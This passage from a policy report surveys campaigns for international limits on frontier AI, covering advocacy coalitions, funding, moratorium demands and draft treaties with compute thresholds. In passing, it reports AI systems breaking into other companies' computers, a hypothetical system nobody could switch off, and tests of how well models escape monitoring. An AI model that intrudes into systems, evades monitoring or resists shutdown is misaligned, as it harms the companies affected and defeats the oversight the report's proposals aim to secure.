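It is hard to say how much the Call influenced him. The security incidents that summer gave him other reasons, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic between the speech and the letter. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes another possible source, a July session in Geneva on putting red lines into practice, held by Türk's office and two coalitions of digital rights groups. Participants said that some AI systems were incompatible with human rights and that governments should prohibit or suspend them. The Call's organisers probably helped make the term "red lines"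 familiar, but others used it too.

### A narrower demand

On 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which organises AI safety meetings around diplomatic events, made a more specific request. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI, until developers can do it safely. The signatories fear that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between AI and the institutions trying to control it.

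They point out that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and ask governments to turn these into a common threshold that outsiders verify. They also want an authority with power over systems that companies use only internally. This matters because a company could speed up its research with a model it never releases. Their other requests include access for independent auditors, compulsory incident reports and ways to shut systems down in a crisis. They urge more countries to join the Norwegian-Finnish initiative, and all its members to open negotiations "now".

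This is a better basis for negotiation than ten examples, but it has no threshold. Developers already use AI to write much of their code, so a complete ban would stop ordinary work. One possible measure is the share of research that AI does with only light supervision, which Anthropic already reports. A company could keep that figure down by having employees approve work they have barely read, so auditors would have to check what employees actually reviewed.

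By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the demand, compared with 70 organisations and more than 200 people at the Call's launch. Four days is too short for a fair comparison, and the Call's organisers had spent months preparing it. Still, some of the Call's signatories might not accept a limit on research that AI companies regard as central to their business.

### Where the deadline stands

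The deadline is 31 December 2026, and governments are almost certain to miss it. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the next Dialogue for 3–4 May 2027 in New York. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that session, so it is a poor place to begin a negotiation that could take years.

The organisers have not announced a new date. In their September statement, they mention the deadline but do not explain why governments are about to miss it. The closest they come to explaining it is to say that dealing with the risks takes time and that AI advances faster than institutions can respond. This is true, but in 2025 they gave it as a reason for acting within fifteen months.

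Canada's deadline for the landmine treaty was slightly shorter than the Call's, and governments met it. But Canada's foreign minister set that deadline when dozens of governments already favoured a ban, and he risked his own reputation by inviting others to a signing. People outside government set the Call's deadline, so no minister would be embarrassed by missing it.

The organisers call their project a campaign, as does Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO in CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. The term has some merit, since CeSIA and The Future Society still manage the project after more than a year, and it has supporters in many countries and regular contact with diplomats. No earlier public statement on AI had comparable follow-up.

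The organisations that signed the Call have agreed only that red lines should exist, and signing doesn't require them to lobby their own governments. The Call is therefore closer to an expert statement with a capable secretariat than to a campaign. It could become a campaign if those organisations chose one red line and pressed their governments to propose it.

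## Who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and do they act together?

Dozens of organisations now ask governments to limit frontier AI. Some have worked on the danger of extinction for years, while others came to the subject recently from trade unions, churches or human rights groups. They cooperate more than they did in 2023, and more than fifty of them belong to a coalition with its own chief executive. But they ask for different things, and there is no sign of a joint delegation that could press for any of them in negotiations.

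### Five organisations and how they work

The Future of Life Institute calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, puts its staff at more than 35 in the United States and Europe. In September its president, Aguirre (2026), asked every country to adopt four measures, set out in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Companies would need one licence to develop a system and another to release it. They would be liable for harm, and their executives would face criminal penalties if the harm was significant. Governments would halt work on the most dangerous capabilities and close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. The last measure would suit a coalition of smaller states, because a country can close its market without a treaty or American consent.

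One of the institute's successes with a government concerned a much narrower problem, harm from AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting such harm. This may well help families in Florida, but the form would not alert anyone to a laboratory losing control of an AI system.

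ControlAI, which began in Britain and also works in the United States, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and concentrates on legislators. Its staff brief members of parliament individually and ask them to sign a short statement in favour of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than a hundred British parliamentarians had signed, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. These signatures are more useful than most on an open letter because legislators can question ministers and vote on bills. But parliamentarians don't instruct diplomats, and a government can ignore a hundred of them if they are spread across several parties.

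PauseAI started in the Netherlands in 2023 and relies heavily on volunteers, who protest outside AI companies and lobby politicians in their own countries. It wants a treaty that stops companies from training more powerful general-purpose systems until they can do so safely and under democratic control. In August 2025 it organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment the company had made at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul. Among AI safety campaigners, PauseAI's national groups most resemble the landmine campaign's local members, though there are far fewer of them and most are in rich countries.

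AI Safety Connect works with diplomats, mainly by holding meetings alongside summits and UN sessions. It helped organise the September 2026 demand for limits on recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can hardly tell how much influence the group has, because conversations with ambassadors leave less public trace than signatures from members of parliament.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, starts from human rights law and rates countries' AI policies. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, five of its members, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), praise a 2021 UN report that recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with international human rights law. While a UN advisory body was preparing its report on AI governance, the Center sent it a five-point plan that proposed an international panel to monitor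 AI's effects on society. Hickok and colleagues say the plan informed the body's recommendations, and the General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025. But the president of the European Commission had proposed an international expert panel in September 2023, and the climate panel was an obvious model, so the Center was probably one of several influences.

### Who pays

Private donors pay for most of this work, and a few of them provide a large share of the money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens then valued at about $665 million. That valuation exceeds the $500 million that ten American foundations have promised over five years to the Humanity AI programme, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Humanity AI covers the arts,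 labour, democracy, education and security, so probably only a small part of its money will reach anyone working on a treaty. Some groups also share donors. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has also backed ControlAI.

The weapons campaigns relied partly on governments. Norway helped ICAN open its Geneva office, and Canada and Germany are among the funders of Landmine Monitor. This support gave critics a reason to question the campaigners' independence, but it also gave the foreign ministry officials who had spent money on the cause a reason to want a treaty. A private donor can pay for more lobbyists than Norway did but can't invite governments to a negotiating conference.

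Private funding also raises doubts about legitimacy. Anderson's complaint that nobody elected the landmine campaigners applies even more to a campaign that depends on a few people with technology fortunes. A minister whose country is short of computing power could reasonably ask why wealthy Americans and Europeans should pay for efforts to restrict computing power.

The donors' location may also influence where campaigners focus their work. According to Hardin, the Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, which opened in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Campaigning in the United States makes sense because the leading companies are mostly American and Congress could regulate them directly. But the weapons campaigns got their treaties by recruiting other governments when the United States refused, and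 advertising to Americans doesn't help with that.

### Four demands compared

Campaigners' demands fall into four main groups, some of which overlap:

| Demand | Main supporters | What it would stop | When the limit would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on frontier AI | Over 60 organisations and experts; PauseAI, for training | All development, deployment and sale | After governments and companies meet set conditions |
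| Ban on superintelligence | ControlAI, Future of Life Institute | AI far more capable than people | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Red lines | Organisers and signatories of the Global Call | Particular uses and behaviours, still to be chosen | No end planned |
| Licences and compulsory tests | Future of Life Institute, many rights groups | Systems that fail a test or lack a licence | No end planned |

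If a company wanted to train a model slightly better than its last one, and an outside laboratory were ready to test it, the moratorium would forbid the training. The ban on superintelligence would allow it as long as the new model remained well short of that level. Red lines would allow it unless the model did something they prohibit, and a licensing authority would decide after seeing the test results. Each proposal would require different treaty clauses, and a government that agreed to compulsory tests might strongly oppose a moratorium.

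Supporters sometimes describe the same demand differently. The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a "prohibition", but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. He said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. This reading might reassure a hesitant government but disappoint people who signed because they wanted the work to stop.

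The demands also rest on different views of the companies. The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes that governments build on and enforce the companies' existing voluntary commitments. The organisations that called for a moratorium a year later consider such commitments inadequate because companies return to fast development after each warning.

Campaigners could treat the four demands as steps, starting with compulsory tests and adding prohibitions later. Until they agree on an order, a foreign ministry that supports compulsory tests can't tell whether campaigners would count it as an ally or accuse it of doing too little.

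### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 about ninety political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans. They did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site that relays reporting by The Verge. This helped the organisers bring together progressive activists and supporters of Donald Trump, some of whom might have refused to come if they had seen the guest list.

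The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 March. It contains 33 principles under five headings, from human control to the liability of companies. According to Hardin, participants wrote it in several workshops, and the coalition then ratified it in New Orleans. The institute had more influence than Hardin's account suggests. Its agenda for the meeting on 26–28 January, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), lists the institute as the author of the preamble, and the published preamble opens with the same words as the one in the agenda.

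The endorsers are varied. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Religious endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed both this text and the one on superintelligence. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when states adopted the nuclear ban, also signed, so the AI campaigners have at least one supporter who has helped win a treaty.

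A union can bring thousands of members to a cause that otherwise depends on scientists and think tanks. Members of Congress are also used to hearing from teachers and pastors, and may take them more seriously than a new organisation that works only on superintelligence. The declaration is accompanied by a March poll of 1,004 likely American voters, in which 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, nearly as many as the 73 per cent who wanted children protected from manipulative AI.

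To get this broad support, the organisers accepted a long list of 33 principles, including a ban on superintelligence, labels for AI-generated content, privacy for users' emotional states and a ban on legal personhood for machines. None of them mentions a treaty or other international agreement, so an endorser can support the whole declaration while working only on American law. Project Liberty Institute endorsed it but noted that the provisions on liability would need "elaboration" before they could become policy.

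The length of the list of organisations can also mislead. It includes serious national bodies, but also small businesses, a river club and a Norwegian upper secondary school. Some names appear twice, including the French Center for AI Safety. The landmine campaign had small members too, but they took on lobbying their ministries, whereas an organisation can endorse the declaration just by filling in a form.

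Ekō, an online petition group, is trying to collect a million individual signatures. Its petition, *Pro Human Declaration* (2026), attacks "tech billionaires" and accuses Elon Musk and Sam Altman of infiltrating government to keep AI unregulated. Such anger may attract signatures, but it is awkward for a coalition whose co-founders include the billionaire Frank McCourt, founder of Project Liberty.

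### The September call for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026, more than sixty civil society organisations and experts issued a much shorter and more drastic text, calling for "an immediate global moratorium" on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, reprints the statement in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The group belongs to IFEX, an international network that defends free expression. Other IFEX members also signed, alongside national, regional and international organisations. The signatories say they work on issues including labour rights, racial justice and the environment.

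They ask governments to impose the moratorium and begin negotiating a binding international agreement. They ask companies to stop immediately and cooperate with regulators, and investors to pause financing and press the companies they own to comply. The appeal to investors follows the example of the weapons campaigns, which persuaded some banks and pension funds to drop makers of nuclear arms. It may have more effect on AI companies than on arms makers, because AI companies need large amounts of outside capital.

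The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify each model against internationally agreed safety and human rights standards before its release, and confirm that operators can contain it and shut it down.
- Companies disclose serious incidents, failed tests and what they spend on safety.
- Companies have a legal duty to find and prevent harm to people and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for firms and executives.
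- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun attempts to contain it.
- Governments set strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The statement comes closer to a demand for a treaty than the declaration does, but it gives no date or forum for negotiations. It defines frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous AI models" that could cause severe or widespread harm to humans. Some older models might meet that definition if criminals used them for mass fraud, so a regulator would need a measure of capability or danger to know which products to stop.

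A ban on deployment would also take models away from hospitals, small businesses and others who already use them. The 2023 pause letter avoided this by covering only the training of new systems. The September signatories included human rights groups that had once complained about exaggerated talk of catastrophe. They asked for a stricter limit than the Future of Life Institute, the organisation best known for such talk, had proposed five days earlier. The institute wanted licences for most systems and a halt only to the most dangerous work.

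### Extinction and present harms

The dispute about priorities was public by the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* records that civil society participants there asked governments to put regulation of "well established harms" first. They pointed to software that influences workers' pay, decides who gets social benefits or identifies people at borders, none of which the extinction statement had mentioned five months earlier.

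Part of the disagreement was about political attention. If ministers spend a summit on systems that don't yet exist, they may put off rules for systems that already deny people work or benefits. Some critics also suspected that warnings about future systems served the interests of AI companies. People who worry most about extinction reply that rules on benefits software would not stop a system that nobody could switch off, and that governments might not get a second chance.

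Both sides have since changed their positions. According to Hardin, Aguirre complained in March 2026 that AI companies had already released systems that "harmed children and ruined lives". The Future of Life Institute also joined more than 40 organisations in a letter asking Congress to protect workers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). It signed after unions and labour groups had delivered the letter, so it supported their demands but had not influenced them.

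Rights groups have also taken up the issue. Fight for the Future has run prominent American campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and war. Its director, Evan Greer, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself" in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The Business and Human Rights Centre gave the September statement a page in its news section, titled *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A day after the statement, the Centre published an opinion article headed *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

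The summer's security incidents probably explain much of this, since an AI system that breaks into another company's computers is a present harm as well as a warning. The companies' own admissions about the danger also helped. Greer argues that people should believe the executives about the danger but not trust them to write the rules.

The two sides still disagree about remedies, most clearly on open models, which anyone can download and change. Fight for the Future wants laws that do not undermine these models or entrench the largest companies. The licences the Future of Life Institute proposes could do both, because a small developer may not be able to afford the tests and nobody can guarantee the safety of a model that anyone can alter. For people who fear a loss of control, the lack of a safety guarantee is a strong reason to restrict open models, but many digital rights groups see these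 models as a check on the power of a few companies.

Military AI also divides campaigners. In June 2026 a group of organisations and individuals called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Their statement, the Association for Progressive Communications' *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as suppliers to the American military. A campaign that wants the American government's support for limits on superintelligence may prefer to avoid this subject, while the groups that signed the statement believe military AI is already causing deaths.

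Organisations that share concerns about AI have also not all signed the same statements. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, are not listed among the endorsers of the Pro-Human declaration. AI Now Institute published a list of signatories to another American joint statement. Some of them, such as Demand Progress Education Fund and Economic Security Project, are also on the declaration's list, but Data & Society, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Fight for the Future are not.

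### Members in Africa, Asia and Latin America

Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America provided many of the votes for the nuclear ban, and ICAN had partners in their capitals. AI campaigners have some support in these regions but little organisation. Media Rights Agenda is a useful link because its director, Edetaen Ojo, signed the red lines appeal for himself and the group, according to its *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*. The Pro-Human declaration's endorsers include the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, the African-Asian Council for AI and Cybersecurity, and entries from universities in Rwanda and Brazil. Some of these entries may represent only one member of staff.

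A better-organised effort, MAP-AI, started in India. It is a project on taking part in AI governance, led by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative. In October 2026 it issued an open letter with 84 signatories, mostly academics, technical experts and civil society groups from the "global majority", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America and their descendants. The signatories asked for oversight that respects human rights and objected that competition between companies and countries was worsening existing inequalities. These concerns differ from the fear of extinction, though they could lead to some of the same rules.

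Many groups in developing countries also want something in return for limits. CADE describes a statement that asks governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI, a principle from environmental agreements under which all countries share a duty but richer ones have to do more. The statement calls for international support for AI that communities in the South develop and run themselves. It also proposes a global moratorium, but on AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as systems that identify people from a distance by their faces. Groups that ask for "a moratorium on AI" may therefore want different things, and a diplomat could easily miss the difference.

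An AI campaign could use the principle of differentiated responsibilities to recruit governments whose priority is building their own AI capacity. It could call for limits on the most dangerous systems and for money, training or access to computing power for countries that accept those limits. The September call for a moratorium contains no such offer.

### A chief executive, but no common policy

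The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which more than fifty organisations launched on 15 September 2026, is the closest thing the campaigns have to a joint secretariat. Its chief executive is Tomicah Tillemann, who also signed the March declaration as president of Project Liberty Institute. The coalition also has an executive director and a steering committee of five organisations: the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Its members come from four continents and include AI Safety Asia, the Atlantic Council and the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

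The coalition has more structure than any earlier attempt to unite AI campaigners. One of its five programmes aims to work with "countries beyond US and China" on shared strategies, which is where a treaty campaign would have to begin. Another coordinates policy at state, federal and international level. Two others involve designing alternative AI technology and creating a market for it. These may be worthwhile, but they could take up much of the staff's time and give some members a commercial interest in particular rules. According to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026), the founding members include investors as well as researchers and activists.

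The coalition is less than three months old, so it is too early to expect results with governments. Its stated purpose, to change the direction of AI "toward human flourishing", is too broad for anyone to oppose or to write into a treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines also began with organisations that did very different work, but they agreed on a total ban at the start.

Much of the activity takes place outside the coalition. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four open letters from July to October 2026. These were the MAP-AI letter, the AI employees' appeal to the US government, a letter from a network of organisations that test AI systems, and one from researchers at two American think tanks. All four supported independent oversight, and three supported common standards. But different groups wrote them without coordinating, and relatively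 few people signed more than one. Pielemeier saw "a critical lack of stakeholder coordination". He has some interest in this conclusion because he directs the Global Network Initiative, which helps to run MAP-AI and presents itself as a place for such coordination. Still, the separate texts and the small number of shared signatories support it.

The same thing happened around the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At a preparatory meeting in March 2026, Anna Oosterlinck spoke for a single organisation in ARTICLE 19's *Informal Stakeholder Consultation On the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In July another coalition of more than fifty organisations and experts presented ten measures to protect children. The children's digital rights group 5Rights Foundation coordinated it, according to Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe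 for children* (2026). Campaigners for limits on AI can therefore gain access to the talks, and some bring an agreed list of requests, but each group's list covers its own subject.

ICAN attends meetings of the nuclear ban treaty's parties as a coalition named in the rules, and its partners have agreed on what they want. This helps most when negotiators offer a compromise, because delegates can quickly find out whether the campaign will support it. If a government offered compulsory AI testing without a moratorium, PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and the September signatories might each respond differently.

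## What treaty texts have AI campaigners written, and has any state used one?

AI campaigners have written several draft treaties, though they disagree on what to demand. The longest draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. There is little evidence that governments have used any of them. The drafts show what states would have to decide and how quickly a number in a treaty can go out of date.

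### From a compute cap to a joint project

Most of the drafts limit "compute", the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, because operations are easier to count than intelligence or danger. The numbers are so large that they are written as powers of ten, where 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros and 10²⁴ is a hundred times smaller.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Its drafters borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Parties would promise to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race and to work towards spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world.

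ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) is more a plan than a treaty text. It begins with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models, which national agencies and an international treaty would enforce. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and recommended a milder "conditional" treaty, in which crossing a compute threshold triggers further requirements for developers.

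Some researchers propose that states build advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes draft treaty text for a joint project with a monopoly on artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which states jointly ran communications satellites. Supporters of a moratorium could hardly back the project, since it would build much of what they want to stop.

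The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI first published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* online to accompany a 2025 book. That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a fuller version. The report is over fifty pages long, so MIRI followed it with an informal *Summary* (2026).

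### How the MIRI draft would work

Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To get permission, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations. It could start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors approved in writing, and could use only methods from an approved list. A lower ceiling of 10²³ would apply to further training of models that already existed when the agreement began.

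Inspectors would enforce these limits by monitoring AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. On optimistic assumptions, they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so people could train small models outside declared facilities, but not large ones. States would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would update the register every 90 days.

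The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Parties would have to stop work on more efficient training and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on compute alone would soon stop working.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, so either could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. A surprise inspection would also need the Council's consensus, so either country could block one at its own sites. Both would therefore keep using their intelligence agencies to check on each other, and parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The Council could amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties.

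This would suit an agreement between the two leading powers, but a coalition that started without them would have to replace the Council, the inspectors and the amendment procedure.

### The middle-power version

Conjecture, a London AI company, has proposed an agreement for countries that can't compete with the United States or China in AI. The agreement focuses on how members would pressure non-members, and leaves most verification to a separate system such as the one in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft.

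| | MIRI draft | Middle-power agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that makes training or AI chips more efficient | AI research beyond agreed red lines |
| Who verifies | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence agencies | A separate verification system |
| Violators | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes | Penalties that rise to complete economic isolation, with force in extreme cases |
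| States outside | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and the same penalties if they try to build superintelligence | Export controls, and limits on selling AI services to members |
| When it takes effect | Not specified | When members have 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population |

Because of the last condition, the first members would not have to provoke a great power while they were few. The European Union and India together would roughly meet it, but the 75 parties to the nuclear ban would not, because most of their economies are small. A campaign that recruited the most willing governments first, as ICAN did, could collect dozens of members without bringing this agreement into force.

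Critics of the proposal point out that the United States could threaten members one at a time, and that the first to give in would escape the punishment. Its defenders have suggested heavy penalties for leaving, which might keep members in but would also give cautious governments a reason not to join.

### Do the thresholds still work?

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of all competitors at release. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some used far fewer, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish said that relying on the higher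 figure had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. He also expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the recommendation is not obviously self-serving.

MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶ and would probably have stopped all these models, though Anthropic has not published the individual figures. But as methods improve, more capable models could be trained within the limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they fall to about a sixth. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years at the slower rate and in about two and a half at the faster one. The ban on research should slow these improvements if it works.

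Smaller training runs are also easier to hide. On the draft's own assumptions about chip speed, a developer who wanted to finish in about four months would need these numbers of H100s:

| Operations | H100s needed | How hard the chips are to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | About 10,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 10²⁵ | About 1,000 | Unclear |
| 10²⁴ | About 100 | Close to the level where it may become quite difficult |

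A treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ would be the easiest to police but would not cover most of this year's Claude models. A limit of 10²⁴ would cover more, but inspectors might have to find clusters small enough to fit in one room.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute. Another commenter replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. A third thought secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. The second commenter has a point about the strongest models, but nobody outside the companies can currently check the compute figures. Companies usually keep these figures secret for commercial reasons, so an agreement would have to require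 companies to report them to inspectors.

Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. Epoch AI, a research institute, expects the number of models above any given threshold to grow quickly as developers use more compute. Regulators would then have to handle many more models or raise the threshold. This would cause more trouble for a licensing system, which has to examine each model, than for a ban, which is meant to prevent any model from exceeding the threshold.

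The MIRI draft has another gap in its limit on further training, the rounds of practice that improve a model after developers first train it on a huge body of text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models did almost equally well in the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. The draft limits each run of further training, but its definitions don't make clear whether several runs on one model count together, so a company could try to stay under the limit by splitting the work.

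The most serious problem is that the draft controls the training of AI models but not the use of existing ones. Scher and colleagues chose this approach because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people use finished models, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is now done by AI suggest that this point is near, so a new version of the draft would probably need an article on running AI systems.

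Since November, researchers have proposed other measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies set common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but found three drawbacks, and warned that companies might put more effort into the later stage. He would combine tests of the finished model's abilities, how well it escapes monitoring and how much it contributes to developing new AI. These tests track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but a developer learns most of the results only after training the model, too late for a ban on training it.

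In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what they use their chips for. In their example, research on more capable AI takes 66 per cent of a company's compute in normal times and 20 per cent during a slowdown. They admit that a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, but estimate that extra auditing could cut the error to about 6 per cent. Diplomats could adapt the proposal for an annex on verification, though it is not itself a treaty text.

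### One clause beside a weapons ban

Scher and colleagues compare their first article with the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids parties to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. A military lawyer can tell from the two-sentence prohibition which weapon it covers and what an army may not do with it.

The first article of the MIRI draft forbids parties to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", or to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because no inspector could test for that, anyone who breaks the draft's training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the ban therefore depends on the numerical limits on training.

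A foreign ministry would probably drop the presumption and ban the measurable act directly. It might write: "Each State Party undertakes never to carry out a training run above the limit in Annex A, and to prohibit such runs by anyone under its jurisdiction." The annex would define a run, specify how to add up several runs on one model, and set the limit, which a technical body could later revise.

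The ministry's lawyers would also scrutinise the promise to assist, or at least not impede, other parties' measures to stop superintelligence in countries outside the agreement. Elsewhere the draft allows military strikes on data centres as a last resort and calls them self-defence. The UN Charter recognises a right to self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and few governments would accept that training a model is an armed attack. A country such as Austria or Ireland, which might otherwise lead the negotiations, would almost certainly cut the passage.

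The draft also has no articles on signature, ratification or entry into force. The 120-day deadline for registering chips runs from the day the agreement enters into force, but no provision determines that day. An experienced treaty lawyer could add standard clauses in an afternoon, but choosing which countries must join before the treaty binds anyone would take much longer, because that choice determines whether the United States or China could delay its entry into force.

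### Has a government used any of this?

A government could use one of these texts by quoting it in a parliamentary motion, adopting its threshold in a policy paper or circulating it at the UN. MIRI reports that many people, including members of both houses of the US Congress, had asked it for concrete legislative proposals, which shows some interest in Congress but not that anyone there used the treaty. The British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement supported binding rules in general, which is different from adopting *A Narrow Path*. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist.

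Other advocates have used the drafts more visibly. The 2023 compute cap built on an earlier proposal, and Conjecture recommends MIRI's articles on verification. Diplomats may also have borrowed from the drafts without saying so. A diplomat could, for example, copy a definition of a chip cluster from a website into an internal paper without leaving a public trace, which would make the borrowing hard to prove.

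### When should campaigners draft?

Scher and colleagues argue that leaders need measures ready to negotiate when they decide to act. After an AI disaster, governments might accept limits for a few weeks that they had refused for years, and officials without a draft could waste that time on definitions. Austria's landmine drafters were able to borrow from earlier treaties, but no existing treaty covers AI training.

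Writing a full text also raises problems that a slogan leaves out. The MIRI team did not have to decide what to do about chips that companies had already bought, or whether governments would have to restrict research, until it tried to design a workable ban on superintelligence. Publishing early leaves time for criticism and revision. In the first version, MIRI advised governments against starting with smaller steps, but by November it had added a staged plan that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

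Campaigners have good reasons to leave most of the drafting to lead states. Governments defend a text more readily if they wrote it, and they know which wording their own ministries and parliaments will accept. MIRI admits that its authors are not policy experts, and Scher and colleagues agree that the parties should draft the real agreement. A complete draft also lets opponents attack its most extreme article. A government that only wanted compulsory tests could have to answer questions about bombing data centres. Campaigners who disagree about open models or military AI would also have to argue about every article, long before any state had offered to negotiate.

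Landmine campaigners left the full drafts to Austria and pressed for changes to particular articles. AI campaigners could do the same by preparing short clauses and keeping the numbers in annexes that they update every few months. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their draft anyway. A willing government could begin with the register of large chip clusters. Because the register doesn't limit training or research, some states that would refuse a ban might accept it. Inspectors would also need it before they could enforce any limit on training.

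## Which governments have moved on frontier AI, and did campaigners move them?

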